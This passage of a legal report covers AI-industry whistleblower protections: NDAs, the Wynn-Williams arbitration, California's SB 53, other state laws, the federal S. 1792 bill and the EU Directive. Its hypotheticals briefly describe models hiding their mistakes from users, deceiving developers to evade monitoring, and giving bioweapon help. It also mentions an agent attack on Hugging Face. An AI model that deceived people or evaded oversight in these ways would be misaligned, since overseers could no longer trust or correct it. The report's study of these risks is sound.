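2. Staff would have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Current and former staff could raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, provided they protected trade secrets.
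4. Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The first request would require very little of a company, since it exposes no secrets. The fourth is much harder to accept. The signatories agreed that employees should try an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go public until then. An employer could reasonably ask who decides whether a process is adequate. If each employee decides alone, one with poor judgement could publish something that helps a thief. If the company decides, the promise gives employees little protection.

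In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had also complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. They alleged that its agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive SEC rewards for successful tips. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. Senator Chuck Grassley's office said he had also written to Altman about the alleged restrictions. The SEC seldom confirms investigations, so the lack of a public penalty is little indication of whether the allegations were correct.

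### What American law forbids or excuses

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits impeding anyone from telling the SEC about a possible securities law violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report, or threatening to, breaks the rule. An agreement's wording alone can also break it. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a confidentiality statement used in internal investigations, although the SEC knew of no employee it had stopped from reporting. The rule also applies to privately held companies such as the energy company Monolith Resources, which paid $225,000 in 2023 because its exit agreements required departing employees to give up whistleblower rewards.

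The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity under trade secret law to someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a lawsuit filing made under seal. Employers have to mention the immunity in any employee contract that governs confidential information, or they lose the right to extra damages and legal fees if they sue that employee under the Act. The immunity does not cover breaking into a system to get the documents.

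The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, and can protect them when they speak to the press. In its 2023 *McLaren Macomb* decision, the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement that requires workers to give up these rights through broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The Act does not cover supervisors and managers, and a Board with different members could reverse the decision.

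California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, bars exit agreements that prohibit people from disclosing information about unlawful acts in the workplace. Employers can still protect trade secrets and confidential information that do not involve such acts. California's SB 53 bars contracts that prevent certain reports of catastrophic risk. Britain and the EU void terms that block a protected disclosure.

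| Law | A disclosure it covers | A disclosure it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Telling the SEC that a company misled investors about its safety tests | Giving a newspaper the same evidence |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Showing a lawyer secret training records, in confidence, to report a suspected crime | Showing an outside researcher the records because the model seems dangerous |
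| Federal labour law | Engineers jointly telling a reporter that long shifts are exhausting them | One engineer telling a reporter that the model deceives its users |
| Silenced No More Act | A former employee publicly describing a manager's sexual harassment | A former employee publishing records of a lawful but risky training run |

These laws give the least protection to a person who wants to warn the public about a dangerous model. The SEC rule and the trade secret immunity cover reports to officials or lawyers. The labour and California rules can protect public statements, but mostly those about working conditions or unlawful conduct. The constitutional right to free speech limits the government and generally does not prevent a private employer from enforcing a contract.

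### What the companies now promise

Companies rarely publish their employment contracts, so outsiders have to rely on policies, public statements and what emerges from leaks and lawsuits.

OpenAI's 2024 promise to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers is the clearest commitment. In October 2024 it also published a Raising Concerns Policy, which sets out internal channels and recognises the right to report to government agencies. The researchers it dismissed in October 2026 published an open letter to its safety leadership, and OpenAI replied publicly that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. The exchange suggests that former staff can now criticise the company openly, but its rules on confidential information remain strict.

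Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its earlier severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. It said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns, and that signatories were free to say they had signed. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, it added that any future clause would not prevent people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote that policy in February 2026. A promise in a company policy is weaker than a term in an employee's contract, because the company can change the policy without the employee's consent.

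Meta's commitment is narrower. Its board told shareholders in 2022 that the company did not require "employment agreements" with non-disparagement clauses that would stop staff discussing workplace conduct. Wynn-Williams argues that, because this statement made no exception for older agreements, it meant Meta would not enforce hers. But she had signed a severance agreement, and much of what she wanted to discuss went beyond workplace conduct, so Meta can argue that it never promised her anything. Employees reading such a statement should check which documents and subjects it covers. There is less public evidence about exit terms at Google and xAI.

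### Arbitration and the order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Many employment and severance agreements send disputes to *arbitration*, in which a private decision-maker decides the case instead of a court. Arbitration is usually less public than a trial, and courts can overturn the result only on narrow grounds.

Wynn-Williams signed her severance agreement in September 2017. It forbade "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta, its executives, its products and her departure, and required disputes to go to arbitration. In return, Meta promised not to make such public statements about her. Meta says she accepted these terms with a $780,000 payout (Eslinger, 2026, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*). She says she signed under duress, because she needed health cover and Meta owed her more than $300,000 in expenses, most of which it never paid.

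In March 2025 Wynn-Williams was about to publish *Careless People*, a memoir of her time at Meta. Meta filed for emergency arbitration on 7 March and obtained an order five days later. Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing, and she alleges that Meta sent notice only to an old email address it knew she didn't use. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the emergency arbitrator found Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an order.

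The order required her to stop promoting the book and making critical comments, "regardless of whether" she believed them "true or false". It did not bind her publisher, which had never signed the agreement. The book came out and became a bestseller, but she could not discuss it.

The order also affected what she could tell lawmakers. According to her complaint, the arbitrator wrote on 31 March that she could not hold informal discussions with legislators in the United States or Europe because they might repeat her claims. Nine days later she testified to a Senate subcommittee. Her testimony included a claim that Meta had helped China develop its AI models, according to *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower*, from Senator Hawley's office. She could speak at the formal hearing, but legislative staff often need private conversations beforehand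 to work out what to ask.

Meta is seeking $50,000 from its former employee Sarah Wynn-Williams for each alleged breach, according to the lawsuit as reported by Fortune (2026). Sixteen breaches would cost her more than the payout she had accepted. At the Hay Festival in May 2026, she sat on stage without speaking or nodding while other panellists discussed her case. Mediaite's *'Hostage Situation'* quotes Meta's response: "This is an arbitrator's order, not Meta deciding to silence anyone". That is formally correct, but Meta asked for the order and has asked the arbitrator to punish alleged breaches of it.

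Wynn-Williams sued in June 2026 to have the order overturned. *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in September a federal judge ruled she had waived her challenge by taking part in the arbitration for over a year. Because the ruling was based on her delay, it leaves open how a court would treat someone who challenged such an order immediately. A person facing an emergency order has to decide quickly whether to challenge it, often before finding a lawyer who knows the subject.

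CzechCrunch's *Šířila Facebook po světě, pak popsala temnou stránku Zuckerberga* reported that a fuller arbitration hearing was due in October 2026. The order still applied when she gave the Orwell Lecture in London on 26 November, according to Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*. By then, the provisional order had restricted her for more than 20 months. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an essay in which she described the effect: "So many times I go to say something and just... stop."

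Sayidali and colleagues note that the AI whistleblower bills before Congress would bar agreements, made before any dispute arises, that force whistleblowers into arbitration. This would help a worker who wanted to bring a retaliation claim in court. It is less clear that it would help someone like Wynn-Williams, whose company started the arbitration and who signed her contract after she was dismissed.

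### Which reasons also support non-disparagement

Trade secrets, model weights and unfixed vulnerabilities all justify confidentiality, but a non-disparagement clause does almost nothing more to protect them, because an NDA already covers non-public information. An engineer who publishes non-public reward settings breaks her NDA whether she praises or criticises them. The non-disparagement clause also stops her from voicing critical opinions or repeating unflattering facts that are already public.

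Companies also want staff to argue freely with each other, which is harder if a colleague may publish the argument later. This is a fair reason to keep internal messages confidential, but it hardly justifies preventing a former employee from criticising a released product.

A better argument for non-disparagement agreements is that they protect companies from false accusations. Readers tend to trust former insiders, and a company may be unable to rebut a misleading story without revealing secrets or personal details. But defamation law already allows a company to sue over damaging false statements of fact, and in American law truth is a defence. Under a non-disparagement clause, the company does not have to prove that a statement is false. Meta has called Wynn-Williams's memoir false and defamatory, but she says the company has never filed a defamation claim.

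The strongest case for these clauses is that both sides may want to end a dispute. An employee leaving after a bitter quarrel may welcome the money and a promise that the company won't attack her reputation either. If the terms are mutual and she has a lawyer and a real choice, the law has good reason to respect the agreement. Meta can make this argument about its $780,000 payment. OpenAI's position in 2024 was weaker because it was offering departing employees equity they had already earned.

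A non-disparagement agreement can be fair to both the company and the employee but still affect people who had no part in it. A user harmed by a deceptive model gets none of the severance payment and has no say in the terms. To settle personal disputes without silencing anyone about risks to others, a company could keep a mutual clause about individuals' conduct but exclude safety concerns from it. The NDA would still protect trade secrets.

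## Whistleblower protection in the United States

An engineer's contract may let her raise safety concerns, but her employer can still fire her for raising them because she is probably an at-will employee. Congress and the states have made exceptions to at-will employment for whistleblowers, most of which cover a single subject.

Separate federal laws protect nuclear and airline workers who report safety violations, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, part of the Labor Department, handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 such laws, but none specifically addresses AI. If a listed AI company lied to investors about its safety tests, an engineer who reported the lie could rely on Sarbanes-Oxley. If the company described the tests honestly and released a dangerous model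 anyway, she would probably have no federal protection for warning an official, unless the danger related to a government contract.

Courts in most states also let workers sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed a claim by a man who said an oil company had fired him for refusing to help fix petrol prices. But California courts look for the policy in a constitution, statute or regulation, and until recently hardly any of those addressed the dangers of AI models.

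### California's general whistleblower law

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California's law matters more than any other state's. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code covers employees in every industry. It prohibits an employer from retaliating against an employee who gives information to a government agency, to a person with authority over her, or to a colleague with the power to investigate. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, but she is still protected if she turns out to be wrong. The protection applies even if reporting problems is part of her job, which helps people on safety teams.

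Section 1102.5 has three gaps that matter for AI. It protects reports of unlawful conduct but not reports of dangers that break no law, and it covers only employees. It also does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches trade secret confidentiality. A developer could argue that the reward settings and transcripts an engineer showed an official were trade secrets, and she would have to rely on the federal immunity for confidential disclosures to officials.

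### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, widened protection. It gave developers new legal duties, so employees have more violations to report under section 1102.5. It also protects some employees who report dangers that violate no law.

SB 53 places duties on *frontier developers*, defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false statements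 about catastrophic risk, though a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith is not a violation.

Any employee can report a breach of these duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* regards this as the law's main success, because employees can for the first time correct their company's statements about its safety framework, though only to the government. But an employee needs to know that the law applies to her employer. In January 2026 the Institute could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list has probably grown since, but companies seldom publish how much computing they use.

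The protection for reports of lawful dangers is in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added. It belongs only to a *covered employee*, defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". She must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a *catastrophic risk*. That term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

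- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity and information that people could easily find elsewhere. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage, so the law would not protect an employee for warning that a scandal would wipe out investors.

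These limits exclude some serious dangers. The Institute points out that the definition leaves out the risk of a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however much damage the attack would do. It may also leave out a model that would kill hundreds of people in separate incidents over several months, because no single incident would pass the threshold. The Institute also worries that workers will stay silent because they cannot calculate whether a new kind of risk is large enough. New York's general law, by contrast, can cover a danger to one person.

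If an engineer reports the model that writes notes on how to hide its mistakes, the strength of the engineer's case depends largely on whom the model deceives. SB 53's definition of a *critical safety incident* includes a model that uses deception to get past its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Notes about hiding coding errors from a user don't clearly meet that definition. The engineer would have a much stronger case after finding notes in a highly capable model about getting past the company's monitoring, which come much closer to meeting it.

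The attack on Hugging Face shows how high section 1107.1 sets the threshold for protection. There is no public sign that OpenAI's agents injured anyone or caused anything near $1 billion in damage. An employee who had warned the attorney general of exactly this attack beforehand might have had no protection unless she had reason to fear something much worse.

### Who may receive a report, and what happens to it

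A covered employee may report such a danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct it. She may use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline.

The Office of Emergency Services is not among these recipients, although developers must send it their incident reports. It is a government agency, so section 1102.5 would protect an employee who told it about a violation of law. But an engineer who told it about a danger that broke no law, reasonably thinking it was the right place to go, might lose her protection. State legislators, journalists and outside evaluators are also missing from the list. Mikita Balesni says OpenAI dismissed him for talking too much to third-party safety organisations, and neither section protects disclosures to such organisations.

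SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation, so in practice it needs a way to message someone it can't identify. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, but not with an officer or director accused in the report. This gives directors information that managers would otherwise control.

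Anonymity offers limited protection, since only a few people may have seen the evidence. The Institute also found that under SB 53 an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the internal channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. If she reports in good faith without reasonable cause and the company identifies her, the law may not protect her.

Employers must tell covered employees about these rights. A developer can either display a notice at its workplaces, with equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or send a written notice each year and make sure that covered employees acknowledge it. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advised employers to notify all employees. The statute requires notice only to covered ones, but notifying everyone would still be better practice, because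 other employees have rights under section 1102.5, and a worker who doesn't know whether she is covered is unlikely to ask her manager.

If a developer retaliates, the employee can sue, recover legal fees if she wins, and ask the court for an immediate order, such as one returning her to her job while the case continues. In deciding whether to grant the order, the court must consider how her treatment might discourage her colleagues from reporting. The order stays in force during an appeal. Once she shows that her report contributed to how she was treated, the law shifts much of the burden of proof to the employer.

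California's labour commissioner can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for retaliation, while the attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework or makes false statements. The Institute calls the $10,000 maximum meagre, which it is for a company with revenue above $500 million. An employee's own lawsuit is a more serious threat, especially if she has lost valuable shares.

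It is less clear what the attorney general would do with a warning. The Institute notes that he has no clear mandate to act when no one has broken the law, that the Office of Emergency Services cannot clearly force a company to change course, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. He may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency after strongly considering trade secrets and security. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. From January 2027 he must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the reports he has reviewed, which will be the first official evidence of whether anyone uses the law.

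### Which workers count

The main dispute about SB 53 is over who counts as a "covered employee". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. Read narrowly, the term might include only the few members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risk. The Institute thinks it probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way, but that a court may have to decide.

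The text supports the broader reading. The Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to model weights that results in loss of property, so people who protect the weights from theft are responsible for addressing the risk of such an incident, even if they have never worked on AI safety. By the same reasoning, an engineer who trains models and has to respond when monitoring flags dangerous behaviour should qualify. The legislature also directed that SB 53 "shall be liberally construed".

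But the definition of "covered employee" can't include everyone, because section 1107.1 expressly preserves the rights of "employees who are not covered employees". Those people can report violations under section 1102.5, so "illusion" seems too strong for the law as a whole. It fits better for someone outside the safety and security teams who sees a danger but knows of no violation.

Independent contractors have neither protection. This is a serious omission, since developers often use them to attack models in search of flaws. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on a model's risks, as well as all of a developer's employees.

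A company's label does not decide whether a worker is a contractor, though. Under the test in section 2775 of the California Labor Code, a worker is generally an employee unless the company shows that he is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade of his own. A person who spends every week testing models for an AI developer would often not meet all three conditions, and would then legally be an employee. California exempts some professionals and business-to-business arrangements from the test, so a consultant with many clients probably remains a contractor.

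Staff of an outside evaluation firm are employees, but not the developer's. A California appeals court held in *McVeigh v. Recology* (2013) that section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code can protect people who report wrongdoing by third parties. An evaluator's employee who reported a developer's violation might therefore have a claim if the evaluator fired her. She would have little recourse if the developer asked the evaluator not to send her back.

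### Three workers with the same warning

Suppose three people learn that a new model is trying to evade its developer's monitoring and can give expert help with biological weapons, but none of them knows of any law that has been broken.

If a safety researcher who is a covered employee reports a danger to the attorney general, a listed recipient, her protection depends on whether she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is serious enough. It would also help her to compare the company's conduct with its published framework. If the company promised to review such a model before using it internally and didn't, she can also report that violation, and she would not have to estimate casualties to do so.

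A sales employee hears the same facts from the researcher and makes the same call. He is almost certainly not responsible for managing critical safety incidents, so section 1107.1 does not protect his report. Section 1102.5 would protect him if he reasonably believed that the company had broken the law. He may be better placed than the researcher to notice some violations. For example, if the company has given him material telling customers that the model passed a test he knows it failed, he can report that statement as misleading. But if he can report only the danger itself, the company can legally fire him for a warning that would have been protected if the researcher had given it.

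Neither section protects disclosures to the press, so a contractor who tests the model and goes to a newspaper would have no protection under them, even if he is an employee under section 2775. The same would have been true of the safety researcher. The developer could end the contractor's work and sue him for breaking his NDA, though it probably could not stop the newspaper from publishing the story.

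There are reasons to treat the first two workers differently. The Institute acknowledges that people who work on critical incidents are best placed to judge them, so limiting protection to them should produce better-informed reports. The sales employee may have misunderstood what he heard, and the attorney general's office has few specialists who can tell good reports from bad ones. A high threshold also keeps ordinary product complaints out of a channel meant for catastrophes.

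These arguments justify checking reports carefully, but they are weak reasons for letting a company punish people for making them. The sales employee would still need reasonable cause for his belief, and second-hand rumours might not be enough. His report would stay with officials who must take account of trade secrets.

A California Assembly committee analysis listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress among its opponents. Three other business groups opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. According to the analysis, some groups might not have updated their positions after the latest changes to the bill.

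The high threshold also excludes non-catastrophic dangers. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the real reason, objections like hers would hardly ever meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. An employee who raised one would need to point to a law that the product would break to qualify for protection.

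### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes safety and reporting duties on large developers but has no whistleblower section like the one in California's SB 53. New York workers rely instead on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, a general statute that is more generous than SB 53 in some respects. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law, and it sets no minimum number of casualties. It also covers former employees and many independent contractors. Once the RAISE Act is in force, section 740 will also cover reports that a developer has breached its duties under the Act.

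The main drawback of section 740 is that a worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer about a problem, and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix it, before going to a public body. She can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious or she reasonably believes that her supervisor would destroy the evidence. A worker who answered the New York attorney general's 2026 call for reports without telling her employer first would still need one of these exceptions.

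The Illinois Whistleblower Act mainly covered unlawful conduct until an amendment extended it, from January 2025, to reports of substantial and specific dangers. Employees must believe in good faith that such a danger exists, and may report it internally or to a government agency. As in California, genuine independent contractors are not covered. Illinois's frontier AI measure, SB 315, creates more duties whose breach employees can report.

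Section 31-51q of Connecticut's General Statutes prevents private employers from disciplining employees for speech that the federal or state constitution would protect. In most states, only government workers have this right. In *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors* (2015), Connecticut's Supreme Court held that the statute can cover speech made as part of the job when the subject is serious wrongdoing or a threat to health and safety. An engineer in Connecticut who spoke to a newspaper might therefore have a claim where one in California would have none. The claim would fail if her speech substantially interfered with her work or working relationships, and a company would surely argue that leaking its secrets did. No leading frontier developer has its headquarters in Connecticut, so few of the people who see dangerous models are likely to benefit.

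The table applies these laws to the three workers, assuming the first two know of a danger but no violation. The last column shows what the main federal proposal would do.

| Report | California | New York | Illinois | Federal bill S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher tells the state attorney general | Protected if the danger meets SB 53's threshold | Protected, usually after she tells her employer | Protected if she believes in good faith that the danger is substantial and specific | Probably protected if the company failed to respond properly |
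| Sales employee tells the state attorney general | Not protected | Same as the researcher | Same as the researcher | Same as the researcher |
| Contractor tells a newspaper | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal law would give workers in every state the same minimum protection. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025. Its first co-sponsors were two other Republicans and three Democrats.

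The bill would protect reports on two subjects. The first is an *AI security vulnerability*, a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire technology at or beyond the state of the art. An engineer could report poorly protected model weights without having to estimate the damage a thief might do. The second is an *AI violation*, which is either a breach of federal law related to AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

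This test is much easier to meet than SB 53's because the danger need not threaten 50 people. But it depends on how the company responds, so an engineer who calls a regulator the same day she discovers a danger may have trouble showing that the company failed to respond. She would be safer if she told a manager first, which the bill also protects, and went to the regulator if nothing happened. The definition also omits breaches of state law, so a developer's failure to follow its California framework would count only if it also broke federal law or left a serious danger unaddressed.

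The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they work on safety. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else at the company with the power to act. As in California, the list of recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker for work, which limits its protection for the staff of embedded evaluators. METR pays its own researchers, so the bill would protect them against retaliation by METR, but the company they are examining could still remove them. A freelance tester whom the developer pays directly would be protected against retaliation by the developer.

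Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. The bill does not specify whether back pay includes shares that would have vested. At companies where equity makes up much of the pay, including those shares could matter more than doubling back pay.

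Workers could also miss the deadline for an initial complaint. The complaint would follow the procedure for airline whistleblowers, which allows only 90 days, and the bill sets no different period. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights a six-year limit for filing a claim, but that limit applies to the lawsuit in federal court. A worker who waited a year to complain could probably not use the law at all.

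Employees could not waive these rights by contract. California would struggle to match the bill's ban on forced arbitration, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode a California law against making workers accept arbitration as a condition of employment. California goes further on confidentiality agreements. SB 53 forbids developers to enter into contracts that block protected reports, whereas the federal bill would only make such clauses unenforceable, so a departing employee might still sign one, believe it was binding and not report.

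Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to widen the current proposals before it passes them. Protection for outside evaluators' staff and a longer initial deadline would fit easily into the existing text. Protecting disclosures to the press would be much harder, because a company cannot recover a secret that a newspaper has printed. Congress could limit that protection to cases where officials had received the report and failed to act within a set time. The bill offers no reward for information, though existing federal reward programmes might cover some AI cases that also involve fraud.

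### What happened in Congress

Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office. Cassidy chaired the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, which had to consider the bill. Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule it himself.

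In late September 2026, according to Legal 500, Grassley tried to get around this by asking for *unanimous consent*, under which the Senate passes a bill at once unless a senator objects. Legal 500 does not name an objector or say how the attempt ended, but reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, but those appear to have been other bills.

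Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. Congress could still attach the text to a larger bill in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add measures on AI chip exports to the annual defence bill, but mentions no similar effort for whistleblowers.

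Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will choose the committee chairs from January, which removes one obstacle to the bill. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) notes that they still lack the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override a veto. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, it would need the votes of four Republican senators and probably President Trump's signature.

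The whistleblower bill probably has a better chance than most AI legislation, since three of its original sponsors were Republicans and it requires no licence, test or audit. But it had the same advantages in a Republican Congress, with a senior Republican as sponsor, and still had not passed after 16 months. Supporters will have to persuade the new majority to give it time that could go to data centres, chip exports or investigations. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies bipartisan openings on AI but describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain.

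### Could federal law override the states?

Under the US Constitution, Congress can override, or *preempt*, state law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. The contract exception might affect some people working on military systems.

S. 1792 contains no clause that overrides state law. If Congress passed it in its current form, a worker in San Francisco could also use SB 53, and a contractor in New York could still rely on section 740. The risk to state protections comes from broader proposals for a national AI framework, some of which would replace state rules with federal ones.

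*December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding some funds from states that have them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, though the Justice Department can ask a court to strike one down. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that "an executive order can't block states". The White House then asked Congress for a national framework that would displace much of the states' legislation.

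The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has been one attempt to enact that idea. In November 2026 Lau and colleagues relayed a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting it to override only state AI laws less stringent than the federal one. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who also supports the federal whistleblower bill, had not agreed to the changes.

A court could easily decide whether a state's reporting deadline is "less stringent" than a federal one, because 15 days is longer than ten. Whistleblower protections are harder to compare. SB 53 sets a much higher threshold of danger than S. 1792, but it bans contracts that the federal bill would only refuse to enforce. If Congress told courts to compare whole statutes, a court might throw out the stronger parts of California's law along with the weaker ones. Comparing them clause by clause would avoid this, but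 workers and employers would have to work out their rights from two laws.

A broader override of state laws on frontier AI could remove section 1107.1 altogether. It would be less likely to reach section 1102.5, which applies to every industry and already protects reports of federal violations. If section 1102.5 survived, employees would still be protected when reporting a breach of any federal duties that replaced California's, but a safety researcher would lose her protection for reporting a danger when no law had been broken. A sentence in the federal statute preserving state whistleblower and employment laws would prevent that. It would add little burden for developers, because they already have to comply with those laws.

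## Whistleblower protection in Europe and Asia

A safety researcher in California who wants to warn officials about a dangerous model can rely on SB 53, a state law written for AI. In Ireland or the UK, she would depend mainly on general whistleblower laws, which cover more kinds of workers and more subjects than SB 53. In Japan or South Korea, she would have to show that the company had broken, or was about to break, one of several hundred listed statutes.

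### The EU Whistleblower Directive

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets the minimum protection that member states must give people who report breaches of EU law. A directive binds governments, so each country had to pass its own version by December 2021. A worker who suffers retaliation sues under her own country's law.

The Directive protects people who learned of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees and anyone working under a company's contractors or suppliers. It also protects people who have left, and job applicants for anything they learned during recruitment. For example, a candidate who saw falsified test results at an interview would be protected if they reported them.

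The protection also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report, people who helped the reporter in confidence, and organisations that the reporter works for. Early cancellation of a contract for services counts as retaliation. If an outside evaluator's employee reported a developer's breach and the developer ended the evaluator's contract in response, the evaluator itself might therefore have a claim, which American law would hardly ever give it. An evaluator that works without a fee might first have to establish that it has a contract for services.

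The EU Whistleblower Directive would probably not protect someone who tests a chatbot from their own account, because they have no working relationship with the developer.

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety, consumer protection, public health, privacy and network security. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording. Workers can also report a breach that is very likely to happen, or an attempt to conceal one. They need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and that the Directive covers it, and they stay protected even if they turn out to be wrong. EU countries must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

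She can report in two ways:

- **Inside the company.** Companies with 50 or more workers must run a confidential reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and another three months to tell the reporter what they are doing about it.
- **To a public authority.** Each country names authorities to receive reports. They must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months, or six in justified cases.

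Governments should encourage people to try the company first, but a worker may go straight to the authority.

The conditions for going public are much stricter. A worker may go public if she has told an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. She may also go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible. The same applies if she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, perhaps because someone might destroy the evidence.

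An engineer who reported to her company, waited for its answer and then reported to an authority could wait more than nine months before the first condition allowed her to speak publicly. A developer might release several models in that time. The exception for imminent danger would be more useful to her, but a court would decide afterwards whether her grounds for using it were reasonable.

A worker cannot sign away her rights under the EU Whistleblower Directive, even in an arbitration agreement. She does not violate her NDA by disclosing confidential information if she reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach, and the same applies to trade secrets. The Directive gives her no immunity if she committed a crime, such as hacking, to get the information. It also leaves national rules on classified information in place.

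### When AI breaches became reportable

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. It took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that delayed several other parts of the Act, came into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes.

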